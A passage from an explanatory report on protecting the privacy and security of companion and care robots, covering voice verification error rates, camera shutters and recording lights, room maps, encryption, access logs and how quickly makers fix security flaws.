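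A robot could use a depth sensor all day and turn on an ordinary camera only when needed. The households in Li and colleagues' study wanted to turn the camera on with a spoken command. A person who has fainted cannot give one, so a care robot would also need to turn the camera on when it detects a possible fall. The camera would then take pictures during every false alarm as well.

### Knowing who is speaking

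The Stockholm groups wanted a robot to recognise its owner by voice. To do this, the robot stores a voiceprint, which is a set of measurements taken from samples of the owner's speech, and compares each new speaker's voice with it. This safeguard therefore requires biometric data about the owner and an analysis of every visitor's voice. Deleting a visitor's measurements right after the comparison limits the harm to that visitor.

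Any voice check sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly rejects the robot's owner 3% of the time. If she speaks to the robot 40 times a day and it checks every time, it will reject her about once a day, which would upset anyone and bewilder someone with dementia. If it checks only before revealing something private, perhaps twice a day, it will reject her about twice a month. A looser check would reject her less often but might accept her daughter, whose voice may resemble hers. A cold or a stroke can also change a person's voice.

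Leaked recordings can also defeat the voice check, because software can imitate a voice from a short sample. Eiliko's maker kept sound recordings where anyone could play them. A user cannot change her voice as she would a stolen password. For the most sensitive entries, it is safer to combine a lenient voice check with a second check, such as a tag on a bracelet or a tap on the screen. A tag would also suit people who cannot remember a code.

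### Separate profiles and closed rooms

Separate profiles work well for things that belong to one person, such as a medicine list, but less well for conversations, which often concern several people. If Daniel's mother tells the robot about his job, the remark goes into her profile, and he cannot see it. Letting people see any recording they appear in raises the problem of biometrics again, because the robot would have to recognise their faces. The person who sets up the profiles, in many families a daughter, may also be able to open them all. A robot should show its user, in words she understands, who can open every profile.

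A mobile robot that stays out of the bedroom after nine in the evening gives its user some physical privacy and records less, but its microphone may still pick up sounds through the door. The bathroom is harder, because it is the first room most people would close to the robot, but also one where they can slip on a wet floor. A motion sensor or an alarm cord there would be better than letting the robot in.

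To stay out of a room, the robot needs a map that shows where the room is. Outsiders could get maps from the Romo and Shark vacuums. If the map had labels such as "bedroom" and "closed from nine", an intruder could also learn where Ruth sleeps and when. The robot can keep the map on its own disk, since it does not need a server to avoid a doorway. An intruder who controls the robot can ignore the rule against entering the room, but a closed door stops most wheeled robots whatever their software does.

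### Shutters and recording lights

A plastic shutter over the camera lens cannot be opened over the internet. It does not block the microphone, which probably collects more information on a companion robot. A switch that cuts the microphone's power would do that, but the robot could not then detect a call for help. Covering the camera may also leave a mobile robot unable to move safely. A user who forgets that she has closed the shutter may rely on fall detection that is no longer working. The robot could remind her once a day, or notify whoever receives its alerts that the camera is covered.

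A recording light helps visitors most, since they have not read any policy. But software controls many of these lights, so an intruder who controls the software can switch on the camera and leave the light off. In 2013, Matthew Brocker and Stephen Checkoway of Johns Hopkins University did this with the camera of some older Apple laptops. The maker can prevent it by wiring the light to the sensor's power supply, so that the light is on whenever the camera is. Even a reliable light does little for a person with poor sight, and most people will stop noticing it after a few weeks.

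### Encryption, access logs and repairs

Ordinary encryption would not have protected the owners of the Romo vacuums, because a server that wrongly accepts a stranger as the owner will decrypt the data for him. End-to-end encryption prevents this by keeping the keys only on the devices of the user and her chosen relatives, which also stops the manufacturer's staff from seeing the data. It suits video calls and photographs but is harder to apply to conversations in the cloud, where the language model needs her unencrypted words to produce a reply.

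Encryption can also weaken with age. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption systems, though it considers the present risk to most households small. Someone could copy an encrypted backup today and keep it until there is a way to read it. A robot maker therefore needs a way to replace its encryption through an update, and it should not store old backups on the assumption that nobody will read them.

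Access logs record who opened which file and when. They are the main defence against misuse by staff, but only if someone reads them. The misuse by Ring's employee went on for months before a colleague noticed. An unread log only helps to establish afterwards how many people were affected. The maker could have software flag any employee who opens many records without a support request, and could send the user or her representative a short monthly list of who has opened her records. If the list includes "support technician, 14 March" and she never asked for help, she can complain. Logs are less useful against an outsider with a valid token, because the entries look like those of an owner.

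Among protective measures, repairs to security flaws have the best data. Of the 255 robot-specific flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database, only 127 (49.8%) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of those in AI software. The true share could be higher, because some makers may have repaired flaws without announcing it, but owners cannot rely on unconfirmed repairs.

How quickly a company fixes a security flaw depends partly on whether the warning reaches the right person. According to Thacker's timeline, a colleague wrote to Bondu's support address at 4:43 in the afternoon, contacted the chief executive on LinkedIn an hour later, and emailed him the report at 6:44. The control panel was offline ten minutes later, and the company had fixed the remaining flaws by the next day. Unitree corrected its cloud service in July 2026 but did not release the new robot software, which owners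 had to install, until 1 September, five days after the researcher had published the method.

A welfare office that buys robots in bulk could write deadlines for fixing security flaws into the contract. It might require the maker to secure an exposed server within a day, repair the robot's own software within 30 days, and confirm both in writing. The contract should also cover what happens when software updates end. If the robot can still give reminders after it is disconnected from the internet, its user could keep it without exposing the microphone to anyone who finds a new flaw.
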